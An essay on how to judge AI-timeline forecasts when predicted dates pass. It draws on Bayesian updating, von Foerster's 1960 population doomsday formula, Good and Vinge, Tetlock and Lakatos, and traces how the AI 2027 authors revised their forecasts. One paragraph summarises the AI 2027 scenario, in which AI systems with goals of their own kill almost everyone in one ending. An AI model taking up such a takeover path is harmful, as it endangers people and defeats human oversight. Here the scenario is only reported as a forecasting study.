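Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains a report by Tom Davidson that estimated when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Davidson deliberately used little more than the record of failure so far and how long other ambitious technologies had taken, and he tried several ways of counting the failed attempts. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% if each year since 1956 counted as one attempt, 8% if each 1% increase in the total researcher-years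 spent on AI counted as one, and 15% if each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system did.

Those estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because they ignored how close AI systems had come to the goal, and that evidence is much stronger in 2026. But the choice of what to count still affects how fast a credence should fall. If we count 1% increases in computing power, a year in which it quadruples contains about 139 of them, while a year in which it stays level contains none and so provides no evidence.

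Davidson also had to decide how firmly to hold the starting estimate. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula that assumes almost no prior knowledge, would have given the researchers who founded the field in 1956 a 91% probability of AGI within ten years. That is absurdly high, so he started much lower. If a forecaster starts at 1% a year and holds that estimate loosely, a hundred years without AGI halve it to 0.5%. If she has ten times as much confidence in it, the same hundred years lower it only to about 0.9%. Two people can therefore start from the same estimate, see the same evidence, and rationally reach very different conclusions. Each should be able to say beforehand how quickly her estimate would fall.

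Dwarkesh Patel did something close to this in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar work. But he expected the yearly chance of AGI to drop sharply after 2030. Developers had been increasing the computing power used for training more than fourfold each year, and he thought shortages of chips, power and money would prevent that growth from continuing beyond this decade. After that, progress would depend mostly on better algorithms.

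Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives the Singularity a 10% chance each year from 2027 to 2030 and a 2% chance each year after that. Her median date is 2044. If the Singularity hasn't happened by the end of 2030, her median becomes 2065. Anyone could have calculated that new date from her original forecast, though a newspaper could make a 21-year postponement in four years look like a humiliating retreat.

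### Fixed dates

A median that moves later is therefore not proof of bad faith. The invented timeline for the first AI system that can do all the work of AI research had a median of 2030 and a 28% chance of the event by the end of 2028. If 2027 and 2028 pass without it, and the forecaster learns nothing else, she divides each remaining probability by 72%. Her median moves to 2032. Her probability that it happens by the end of 2030 falls from 52% to 33%, and by the end of 2032 from 66% to 53%. If she announced the new median without lowering those two figures, she would contradict herself.

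Changes in a forecaster's expected date are hard to judge by themselves. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if we don't know how uncertain she was at the start, any sequence of expected values, however wild, could come from a rational forecaster. Her expected date might jump from 2030 to 2060 and back because of small changes in the probability she gives to very late dates. Probabilities for a fixed event don't have this problem, because they must lie between 0% and 100%, and we can tell how uncertain she is from the probability itself.

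To judge a forecaster, we should compare the probabilities she gives each year for the same event and deadline. Her probability should fall as time passes without the event, but other evidence can raise it. If she starts at 50% with twenty years left and assumes a constant hazard rate, she should fall to 48% after a year without the event. But if that year also brings a result that is three times as probable if the event will happen by the deadline as if it won't, she should end the year at 74%.

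However, she should be able to name the evidence, and we can estimate how strong it has to be. Ten years without the event would alone bring her down from 50% to 29%. If she is still at 50%, what she has learned in those years should be about 2.4 times as probable if the event is coming by year 20 as if it isn't. The same reasoning applies to sceptics. A sceptic who gives the event a 5% chance by the same deadline and then sees a result with a likelihood ratio of 3 should move to about 14%. If he stays at 5%, he needs to point to opposing evidence strong enough to cancel that result.

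## What happens when predicted dates pass

Forecasters have predicted dates for singularities since at least 1960. Several of those dates have passed, so we can see how the forecasters and their defenders responded.

### Friday 13 November 2026

The most precise date came from a paper about population growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the observation that crowding slows growth in most species, because individuals compete for food. People can communicate, so the three authors suggested that a larger human population might cooperate better against nature and therefore grow at a higher percentage rate. That assumption leads to the formula

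N = K/τ^k

where N is the population, τ is the number of years left until the singularity, and K and k are constants. If k is 1, the population doubles whenever the time left halves. This is the same growth equation that people now use for AI, with p equal to 2.

Von Foerster and his coauthors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve to them. The best fit had K at 179 billion, k at 0.99, and the singularity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. They chose the exact day, 13 November, as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

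The three authors were confident about the year, or at least wrote as if they were. They calculated that Napoleon could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 30 years, and that they could predict it to within about 10, because they had to extrapolate beyond their last observation by only 4% of the period they had studied. This argument is weak because the population was supposed to become infinite in that short time. They also ran the formula backwards and found that the first human being must have lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning in the distant past, yet they trusted the pattern to hold for at least three more generations.

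Here is how the formula did. The actual figures are approximate.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth rate by the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 billion | 3.3 billion | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1995 | 5.8 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
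| 2023 | 47 billion | 8.1 billion | 26% | 0.9% |

The world's population stayed above the formula's prediction for more than thirty years, until around 1993 according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). But the formula also requires the growth rate to keep rising, and the actual rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

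Defenders of the formula mostly tracked total population. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two of their articles in *Science*, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Population was still ahead of the formula's prediction in 1987, but only because it had grown so fast in the 1960s. By then the formula required growth of 2.5% a year, and the actual rate was about 1.8%. The growth rate was the better test, because the theory was that more people would mean faster growth. AI forecasts can go wrong in the same way, since benchmark scores can stay ahead of a predicted curve for years after the feedback that was supposed to produce the curve has weakened.

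As late as 2010, *Hominid evolution* maintained that no significant deviation from the formula was clearly observable yet. It used a version of the curve that put the singularity in about 2040, but even that version implied about 8 billion people in 2010, a billion more than there were.

It is hard to tell how seriously von Foerster took his own date. In 1961 the demographer Ansley Coale wrote to *Science* that most of his colleagues had read the paper as a joke and that the theory couldn't withstand scrutiny. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* reports that von Foerster and his two co-authors replied by suggesting he ask a physicist for help with the equations. The historian MacEachern found in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster also wrote a withering rebuttal to another letter, then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned the letter was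 a joke.

The best defence of "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" is that its forecast was conditional. The paper predicted that population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia", and ended by calling for people to halve the birth rate. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, so someone could argue that the world escaped doomsday by taking this advice. But the growth rate peaked only three years after the paper was published, too soon for an article in *Science* to have changed family sizes around the world. And if the paper claimed only that population would become infinite if it followed the formula, the claim was just algebra, and no actual population figure could have counted against it.

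Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports a simpler explanation of what went wrong, from the economist Javier Birchenall. He argues that von Foerster and his colleagues mistook the demography of their own time for a permanent condition. He points out that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated from earlier trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

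### Good and Vinge

I. J. Good gave several dates for the ultraintelligent machine. Open Philanthropy quotes an early guess of 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In his best-known essay, he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he expected it "within a few decades".

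Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, and none was. If he meant a probability of 60%, he gave a 40% chance to there being no such machine. A sceptic who gave the machine a 5% chance would have put the chance of none at 95%. The actual outcome was therefore about 2.4 times as probable on the sceptic's view as on Good's, which is real evidence for the sceptic but far from refuting Good.

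Good, who lived until 2009, had claimed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good returned to this claim in autobiographical notes from 1998 and suspected that he should replace "survival" with "extinction". This revision concerned what the machine would do to people and didn't explain why it was late.

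In 1993, Vernor Vinge mentioned the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. To avoid doing the same, Vinge named fixed years, writing that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described an early sign that the forecast was failing. If machine intelligence was impossible or needed far more powerful hardware than most experts thought, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work.

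Vinge (2010) kept the same schedule in notes for a talk to AI researchers. He noted that computers had become about as powerful as the optimists had predicted, so he had checked something close to the sign he had named. He also told the researchers that if they didn't achieve everything the optimists hoped for, the remaining problems would be "revelations in themselves".

Vinge could reasonably keep his dates. Suppose that by "surprised" he meant a 5% chance that the Singularity would come before 2006 and a 5% chance that it would come after 2030 or never, with the other 90% spread evenly over the 25 years from 2006 to 2030. At the start of 2006, his confidence in that window should have been 95%. After five years without a Singularity, it should have fallen only to 94%. If only the passing of time affected it, it should be 74% by the end of 2026 and 42% by the end of 2029. Most of the fall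 comes after 2024, the year Vinge died.

The window is still open, but another date in the 1993 essay has passed. Vinge wrote in the abstract that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but by 2023 they did not. A fair assessment of his record would count both predictions, with the second as a miss by at least three years.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century. That period ends in 2033, so it is too early to score his forecast.

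### How experts defend failed forecasts

Good and Vinge are only two people, and neither left a detailed account of how he reacted to a missed prediction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied such reactions in 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s until 2003, he asked them to estimate the probabilities of events such as changes of government, wars and recessions. On average, their forecasts were little more accurate than giving every outcome the same chance, and less accurate than simple statistical rules.

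For some forecasts, Tetlock also worked out in advance how much each expert's confidence should change with the outcome. He asked how confident the experts were in their own view of the forces at work, how likely an event was if that view was right, and how likely it was if the main rival view was right. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her view, and gives an event a 90% chance if she is right and a 30% chance if her rivals are. If the event doesn't happen, her confidence should fall to 36%, because that outcome was seven times as probable on the rival view (70% against 10%).

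Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts came true raised their confidence roughly as much as they should have. Those whose forecasts failed lowered theirs much less than their own earlier answers required, and many argued that the failure didn't really count. Some who had expected the Communist Party to keep power in the Soviet Union said that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others thought that overestimating the Soviet threat, if they had done so, was a better mistake than underestimating it. Resistance to changing their minds was strongest among people Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explain most of the world with one big idea. Hedgehogs could easily include both people who expect self-improving AI to transform everything and people who are sure that computers can only imitate thought.

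Here is what four of the defences might look like if someone had predicted an intelligence explosion by 2030 and it hadn't happened:

| Defence | What the forecaster might argue | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost right | AI was doing 90% of AI research by 2030. | She had named that share in advance as a step towards an explosion, and research is still speeding up. |
| Only the timing was off | The explosion will come in 2035. | Her reason for the delay also predicts something that we can check before 2035. |
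| An outside shock | A war cut off the supply of chips. | Progress had been on schedule before the war, and speeds up again once supplies return. |
| A mistake on the safe side | Preparing too early was better than preparing too late. | She can show that being unprepared would have cost far more. |

Any of these defences could be true. Coups do sometimes fail narrowly, and wars do interrupt research. Tetlock complained that experts used the defences selectively, since those who had been right seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong. If a forecaster blames bad luck for her misses, we should therefore ask how much good luck contributed to her successes.

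The defense that a forecast erred on the safe side is different because, even when it is true, it has no bearing on the probability. Preparing for a 10% chance can be wise, but that doesn't excuse someone who told the public the chance was 80%.

### When is a repair legitimate?

Scientists also protect their theories when predictions fail, and they are sometimes right to do so. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, so Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

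The philosopher Imre Lakatos analysed such cases in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). A research programme has a hard core, such as Newton's laws, which its members agree not to question. They also hold auxiliary hypotheses, which they can revise when a prediction fails. Lakatos called a revision progressive if it leads to new predictions and at least some of them come true. If it only accommodates the failure, the programme is degenerating. Both of Le Verrier's planets were reasonable proposals when he made them, because astronomers could look for them, but it was not reasonable to keep believing in Vulcan after decades of failed searches.

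The doomsday formula has had repairs of both kinds. The physicist Sergey Kapitza predicted in 1996 that the number of people added each year would peak around 2007. He later changed the date to 2000, but Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the peak had already passed by then. Kapitza already had the data when he chose the new date, which is why it fitted.

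In Yakovenko's own repair, the hyperbola began only around 1700, with the Industrial Revolution, and held until about 2000. He replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. This repair is risky, and it is good in Lakatos's sense because it predicts something that nobody would have expected from the original formula. The prediction will probably fail quite soon. The World Bank figures he uses put the population at 8.06 billion in 2023, and it has been growing by about 70 million a year, so it should pass his maximum in about 2026.

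Postponing a predicted date can be either kind of repair. Suppose Leila predicts an intelligence explosion by 2030, and in 2031 she changes the date to 2035. If her only explanation is that the problem was harder than it looked, her only new prediction is the later date, and she can give the same explanation in 2036. But she might argue that AI systems designed good experiments and then had to wait for computing power to run them. In that case, companies with more computing power per researcher should have sped up more, and the whole field should speed up when the new data centres open in 2032. If neither prediction holds, she was wrong about the cause of the delay as well as the date.

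Leila's median date should move later as years pass without a Singularity, so she needs to explain only the delay beyond what her original timeline implied.

Changing the definition of AGI is harder to assess. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A company that had promised AGI by 2027 could claim success by redefining it as a system that passes certain exams, or avoid admitting failure by saying the term had never meant much. Sceptics can also change the definition, by adding a requirement such as a body or a sense of self each time a machine meets the previous ones.

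Still, people often have good reasons to change a definition. AI turned out to be far better at mathematics than at many ordinary office jobs, so a single term for "as capable as a person" became less useful than separate forecasts for separate abilities. The change is harmless if the forecaster scores the old prediction by the old definition before making new predictions that could fail. If she skips the scoring, her failed predictions will go unrecorded.

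Lakatos thought people could stay with a degenerating programme for a while, because some programmes recover, but he insisted that they admit how badly it was doing. A researcher can reasonably go on working towards an intelligence explosion after three missed dates, as long as she doesn't hide them from the people who fund her.

### When Prophecy Fails

Critics of the Singularity often assume that believers become more fervent when a date passes. The idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who believed that beings on other planets had sent her messages warning of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and promising that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. Some members gave up their jobs and possessions. Festinger and his colleagues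 sent observers to join the group undercover.

No saucer came and there was no flood. Early that morning Martin announced a new message: God had called off the disaster because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then began telephoning newspapers and looking for converts. The three psychologists saw this as support for Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it unpleasant to hold conflicting beliefs and try to reduce the conflict. In their view, persuading more people that the message was true would make the failure easier to bear.

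Thomas Kelly (2025) disputes nearly all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, which draws on newly unsealed archives. He found that the group had looked for converts well before the flood was due. After the date passed, he argues, Martin recanted, and the group stopped recruiting and soon broke up. The observers had also interfered with the group. They fabricated psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the story. Kelly concludes that the psychologists knew their central claims were false.

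Kelly's criticism seriously weakens the book because he relies on the researchers' own records. Even if he is wrong about their motives, a group that included several people working for the psychologists isn't good evidence of how believers behave when left alone. The case is therefore not proof that failed prophecies strengthen belief or lead believers to seek converts.

The weaker claim, that people can keep a belief after its predicted date proves wrong, doesn't depend on Festinger. In *Prophecy Fails Again*, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden (1962) described a religious group whose members spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. They came out with their faith intact, but they didn't try to convert anyone. Martin went on reporting messages from space for decades under the name Sister Thedra. The flood never came, but she still believed in the beings who had warned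 her about it. In Lakatos's terms, she gave up an auxiliary hypothesis to save the hard core.

Believers in the Singularity can do the same by dropping one date after another without reconsidering the mechanism. We can judge whether a particular person has done this from what they wrote before and after the date, but not from the story of Martin's group.

### When sceptics are wrong

Coale was right about the doomsday formula in the end, but according to SciTechDaily, the formula gave better projections than most demographers did throughout the 1970s and 1980s. Someone who judged the two sides by their accuracy in 1985 would have backed the wrong theory. The demographers had good reason to reject infinite growth, but they still needed to explain why they kept underestimating actual growth.

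Sceptics about AI have been right every year so far to say "not yet", which makes it easy for them to avoid saying anything that could turn out wrong. In his *Scientific American* piece *In the Year 9595*, Shermer (2012) predicted that the Singularity was "10 years away … and always will be". This was a fair joke about receding dates, but the problem with it as a forecast is that nothing could count against it until the Singularity arrived and refuted it.

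Shermer also thought that AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence, a claim that evidence can support or weaken. His main reason was that scientists didn't understand how a roundworm thinks, let alone how a human brain produces conscious thoughts, so they couldn't program a machine to do the same. Since then, engineers have built systems that write software and prove theorems without first solving either problem. That doesn't show that human-level AI is close, but it removes most of the support for "centuries". A sceptic who keeps the same estimate needs a new reason for it, just as Leila needs a reason for her new date. He can reply that the machines aren't conscious only if his original prediction required consciousness. Shermer came close to requiring it, since he opened by asking whether Watson, the IBM computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, knew that it had won.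 But a machine could match people at research without being conscious.

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, forecast rapid progress by AI in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy" (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The proof came with a version that a computer can check. According to Li and colleagues, the Clay Mathematics Institute described the problem about these equations, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, as apparently settled but said that its evaluation would take time. In October OpenAI released hundreds of further manuscripts, then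 withdrew three a day later because of a sign error, leaving 719.

Many others shared Marcus's view. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of that kind was about 2054. Todd, who writes about AI and had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, gave it only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

We can estimate roughly how much such a miss should lower a sceptic's confidence, even though "pure fantasy" isn't a probability. Suppose he is 90% confident that AI can only recombine what people have already discovered. He gives Schmidt's forecast a 2% chance if that is true, and a 40% chance if AI can produce new ideas. When the forecast comes true, his confidence should fall from 90% to about 31%. He could still use any of Tetlock's defences. He could argue that the proofs came from brute computing power,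 or that doubting a company's boasts was safer than believing them. The first argument would be a good repair if he then named problems that brute force can't solve and predicted that AI will fail at them. The second is sensible advice for investors, but it is irrelevant to how likely the forecast was.

Schmidt shouldn't get too much credit either, because many people make bold forecasts about AI and some will come true by luck. We can learn more from the errors, which were mostly in one direction. In October 2026, Todd scored the previous 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions), AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18.

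Todd's review of his own record is a good example of how to handle a miss. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He identified two mistakes. He had half expected progress to return to its slower pre-2024 pace, and he had misread the scale, on which a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He corrected both by the end of 2025, and reports that his forecasts have been more accurate since. He also said that another of his forecasts, that the leading AI companies' combined annual revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, might be too high.

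## How the authors of AI 2027 changed their forecasts

Todd's review covered 18 months of forecasts, but Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, the best-known recent prediction of an intelligence explosion, have much longer records. Since 2018, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has forecast when AGI will arrive. Lifland, an experienced competitive forecaster, has done so since 2021. They work together at the AI Futures Project, a small research group that publishes its changes of mind, usually with its reasons.

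### The scenario and its date

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Lifland summarised the plot in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. OpenBrain's AI gets steadily better at programming, and by early 2027 it does nearly all of the company's coding. China steals the model. An intelligence explosion follows, and within about a year AI is far better than the best people at every intellectual task. In one ending, the companies keep racing, and in 2030 AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and its AI turns out to be safe.

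AI 2027's authors did not think that all this would probably happen by 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the project began in early 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by publication, when Lifland's was 2031. Lifland told AXRP that the team still considered 2027 close to the most likely single year, and that moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, gave the same two reasons for keeping 2027 in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events had only about a 20% chance of moving faster.

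The authors disclosed that 2027 was a mode, but far more people saw the title than the explanation. This caused confusion in January 2026, after the group released later dates from a new model. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old mode with a different kind of figure from the new model, and attributed to Kokotajlo a date on the group's website that was based on Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by less than three years, from 2028 to December 2030. The group accepted that the mistake was easy to make, because it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently.

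### Two forecasting histories

By AGI, Kokotajlo and Lifland mean AI that is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. They also call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI. These are Kokotajlo's medians, as the AI Futures Project reconstructed them:

| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Inferred from the 30% chance he gave human-level AI by 2040 |
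| Early 2020 | About 2050 | He raised that chance to 40% |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None recorded |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None recorded, though he had recently joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Lifland and a colleague persuaded him that AI could pass tests well before it could do the real work |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt |
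| November 2025 | About 2030 | Progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | The group's new model, which he trusted more than his intuition |

Lifland started much later and moved more gradually:

| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | He roughly shared another forecaster's published estimate |
| July 2022 | 2050 | AI did much better than he expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge |
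| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten, but probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent around people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the group's first model, and high scores on AI research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model, with extra years added in case it was wrong |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down |
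| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the second model |
| January 2026 | 2035 | The finished second model, with adjustments |

A shift in a forecaster's median can overstate how much their view changed. Between 2018 and early 2020, the probability Kokotajlo gave to human-level AI by 2040 rose only from 30% to 40%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 would justify that increase, but his estimated median moved by twenty years.

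Lifland's probabilities for a fixed deadline are more informative. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at slightly over 10%, and in July 2022 at about 20%. By January 2026 he put the chance of AGI by the start of 2035 at 50%. If we ignore the small differences between these milestones and deadlines, his odds rose from about 1:9 to 1:1. For that change to be justified, what he learned in those years should have been about nine times as likely if AGI was coming by the mid-2030s as if it wasn't. That is plausible for a period in which AI went from failing most problems in school mathematics contests to writing useful software.

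Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2050 to 2030 within a year, and nobody wrote down why. Lifland could only guess why he had moved his own from 2050 to 2038. Without recorded reasons, we can't tell whether either man was responding properly to evidence in these early changes. From December 2024 onwards, they gave reasons specific enough to check.

### From coding tests to dates

Many of the later changes came from models that convert AI's measured coding ability into forecast dates. The main input is METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. If AI succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people an hour, its 80% time horizon is one hour.

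The group published its first model with *AI 2027*. One version extrapolated the time horizon until it was long enough to indicate a superhuman coder, meaning AI that can do any coding task a company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The group gave some weight to a curve on which the horizon doubled at a steady rate, and about as much to one on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

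In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal took the model apart. The accelerating curve has a strange property. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then all the doublings together take 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. The model's starting point was 15 minutes, but 15 nanoseconds would have led to infinity on the same day:

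| Months from the start | Horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Horizon, starting from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 38 hours | 2.3 millionths of a second |
| 36 | 5 working years | 0.6 thousandths of a second |
| 44 | 9 million working years | 19 minutes |
| 45 | Infinite | Infinite |

The accelerating curve also makes the forecast depend much less on the target. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while a co-author thought six weeks would be enough. AI would reach those two targets more than two years apart with steady doubling, but about eight months apart on the accelerating curve.

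titotal had other complaints. The first version treated the 10% figure as certain, although few assumptions affected the result more. A graph that the authors had shared didn't match what their model typically produced. One of their arguments for acceleration, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, actually pointed the other way.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty, dropped that argument and agreed to correct the graph. They defended the accelerating curve by arguing that AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the horizon must eventually grow faster than any steady doubling. They also said that they couldn't both include every important factor and have good data for each, but that their model was still the least bad available.

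Their argument supports acceleration at some point, but not acceleration that starts now or makes each doubling take exactly 10% less time than the last. titotal had shown that much of what readers might have credited to METR's data came from an assumption about the shape of the curve. Lifland at first doubted that the criticism would change his median much, then decided that it might. In July he moved his median from 2031 to 2033.

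### The second model

The group replaced its first model in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The model extends METR's time horizon, allowing for slower growth in computing power and for the help that AI gives to its own development. This stage ends with an Automated Coder, which is AI that a leading lab would keep rather than keep its human software engineers.
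2. AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

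The group runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and the spread of results gives the probabilities. Some of the values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Each author then adjusts the result for whatever the model leaves out.

With Lifland's central settings, the accelerating version of the first model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The second model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference:

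| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it becomes a superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates of other quantities, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |

The two-year delay came partly from fixing a bug and partly from correcting an oversight. In the first model, if AI made research permanently twice as fast, software would improve twice as fast for ever, because the model left out Thorstad's point that good ideas become harder to find.

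In the second model, an intelligence explosion is possible but not guaranteed. With the central settings, if AI improved only in research taste, each doubling of its contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. But the doublings got faster in 38% of the runs.

The group said it had changed its views more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence. This was candid, but it means that the first model's mistakes and omissions had shifted the forecast by several years.

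Kokotajlo also wrote down what would change his mind in 2026. He would expect AGI sooner if benchmark scores kept rising at their current pace or if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled, and later if revenue no more than doubled. He thought benchmark progress was more likely than not to slow within a year or two.

### Grading the scenario

Because *AI 2027* included numbers, the authors could check how fast events were moving compared with the story. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they concluded that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Some of the results were:

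| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, up from 72% | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| The leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The lead was two months at most |

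A simple average of the individual predictions gave a better score, 75%, but nearly half of those predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead.

The score for time horizons depended on whether growth was compared with the first model or with the graph that titotal had criticised. AI's time horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as the model implied for a scenario at this speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed. The first figure is the fairer test of the model, and the second of what the authors told the public.

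AI 2027 made a more serious error about how much AI was speeding up AI software research, since an intelligence explosion depends on that speedup. Its authors' estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario, mainly because they now thought the original estimate had been too high.

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August 2026 the authors had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of that increase may have come from no longer counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, when AI fell far short on SWE-bench. They also recorded a new miss, because they saw no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as the scenario had predicted.

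### April and August 2026

In the spring, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). New models had kept METR's time horizon growing quickly, and coding agents had become far more useful and popular. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one year instead of three, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

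A simplified calculation shows how much these two judgements matter. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year horizon takes about 12.5 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. Lowering the target to one year reduces the wait to 60 months, and the faster doubling then reduces it to 44.

Both changes were based partly on Opus 4.6. Its test results helped shorten the estimated doubling time, and its performance also helped lower the target. If a model is more useful than its time horizon suggests, that is a good reason to lower the target, but someone impressed by a new model can easily count the same evidence twice.

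Other forecasters reacted less strongly. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the original timeline forecast, moved its median for a superhuman coder only from 2032 to 2031. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) pointed out that the AI 2027 team had gradually moved towards FutureSearch's more cautious view during 2025 before quickly reversing.

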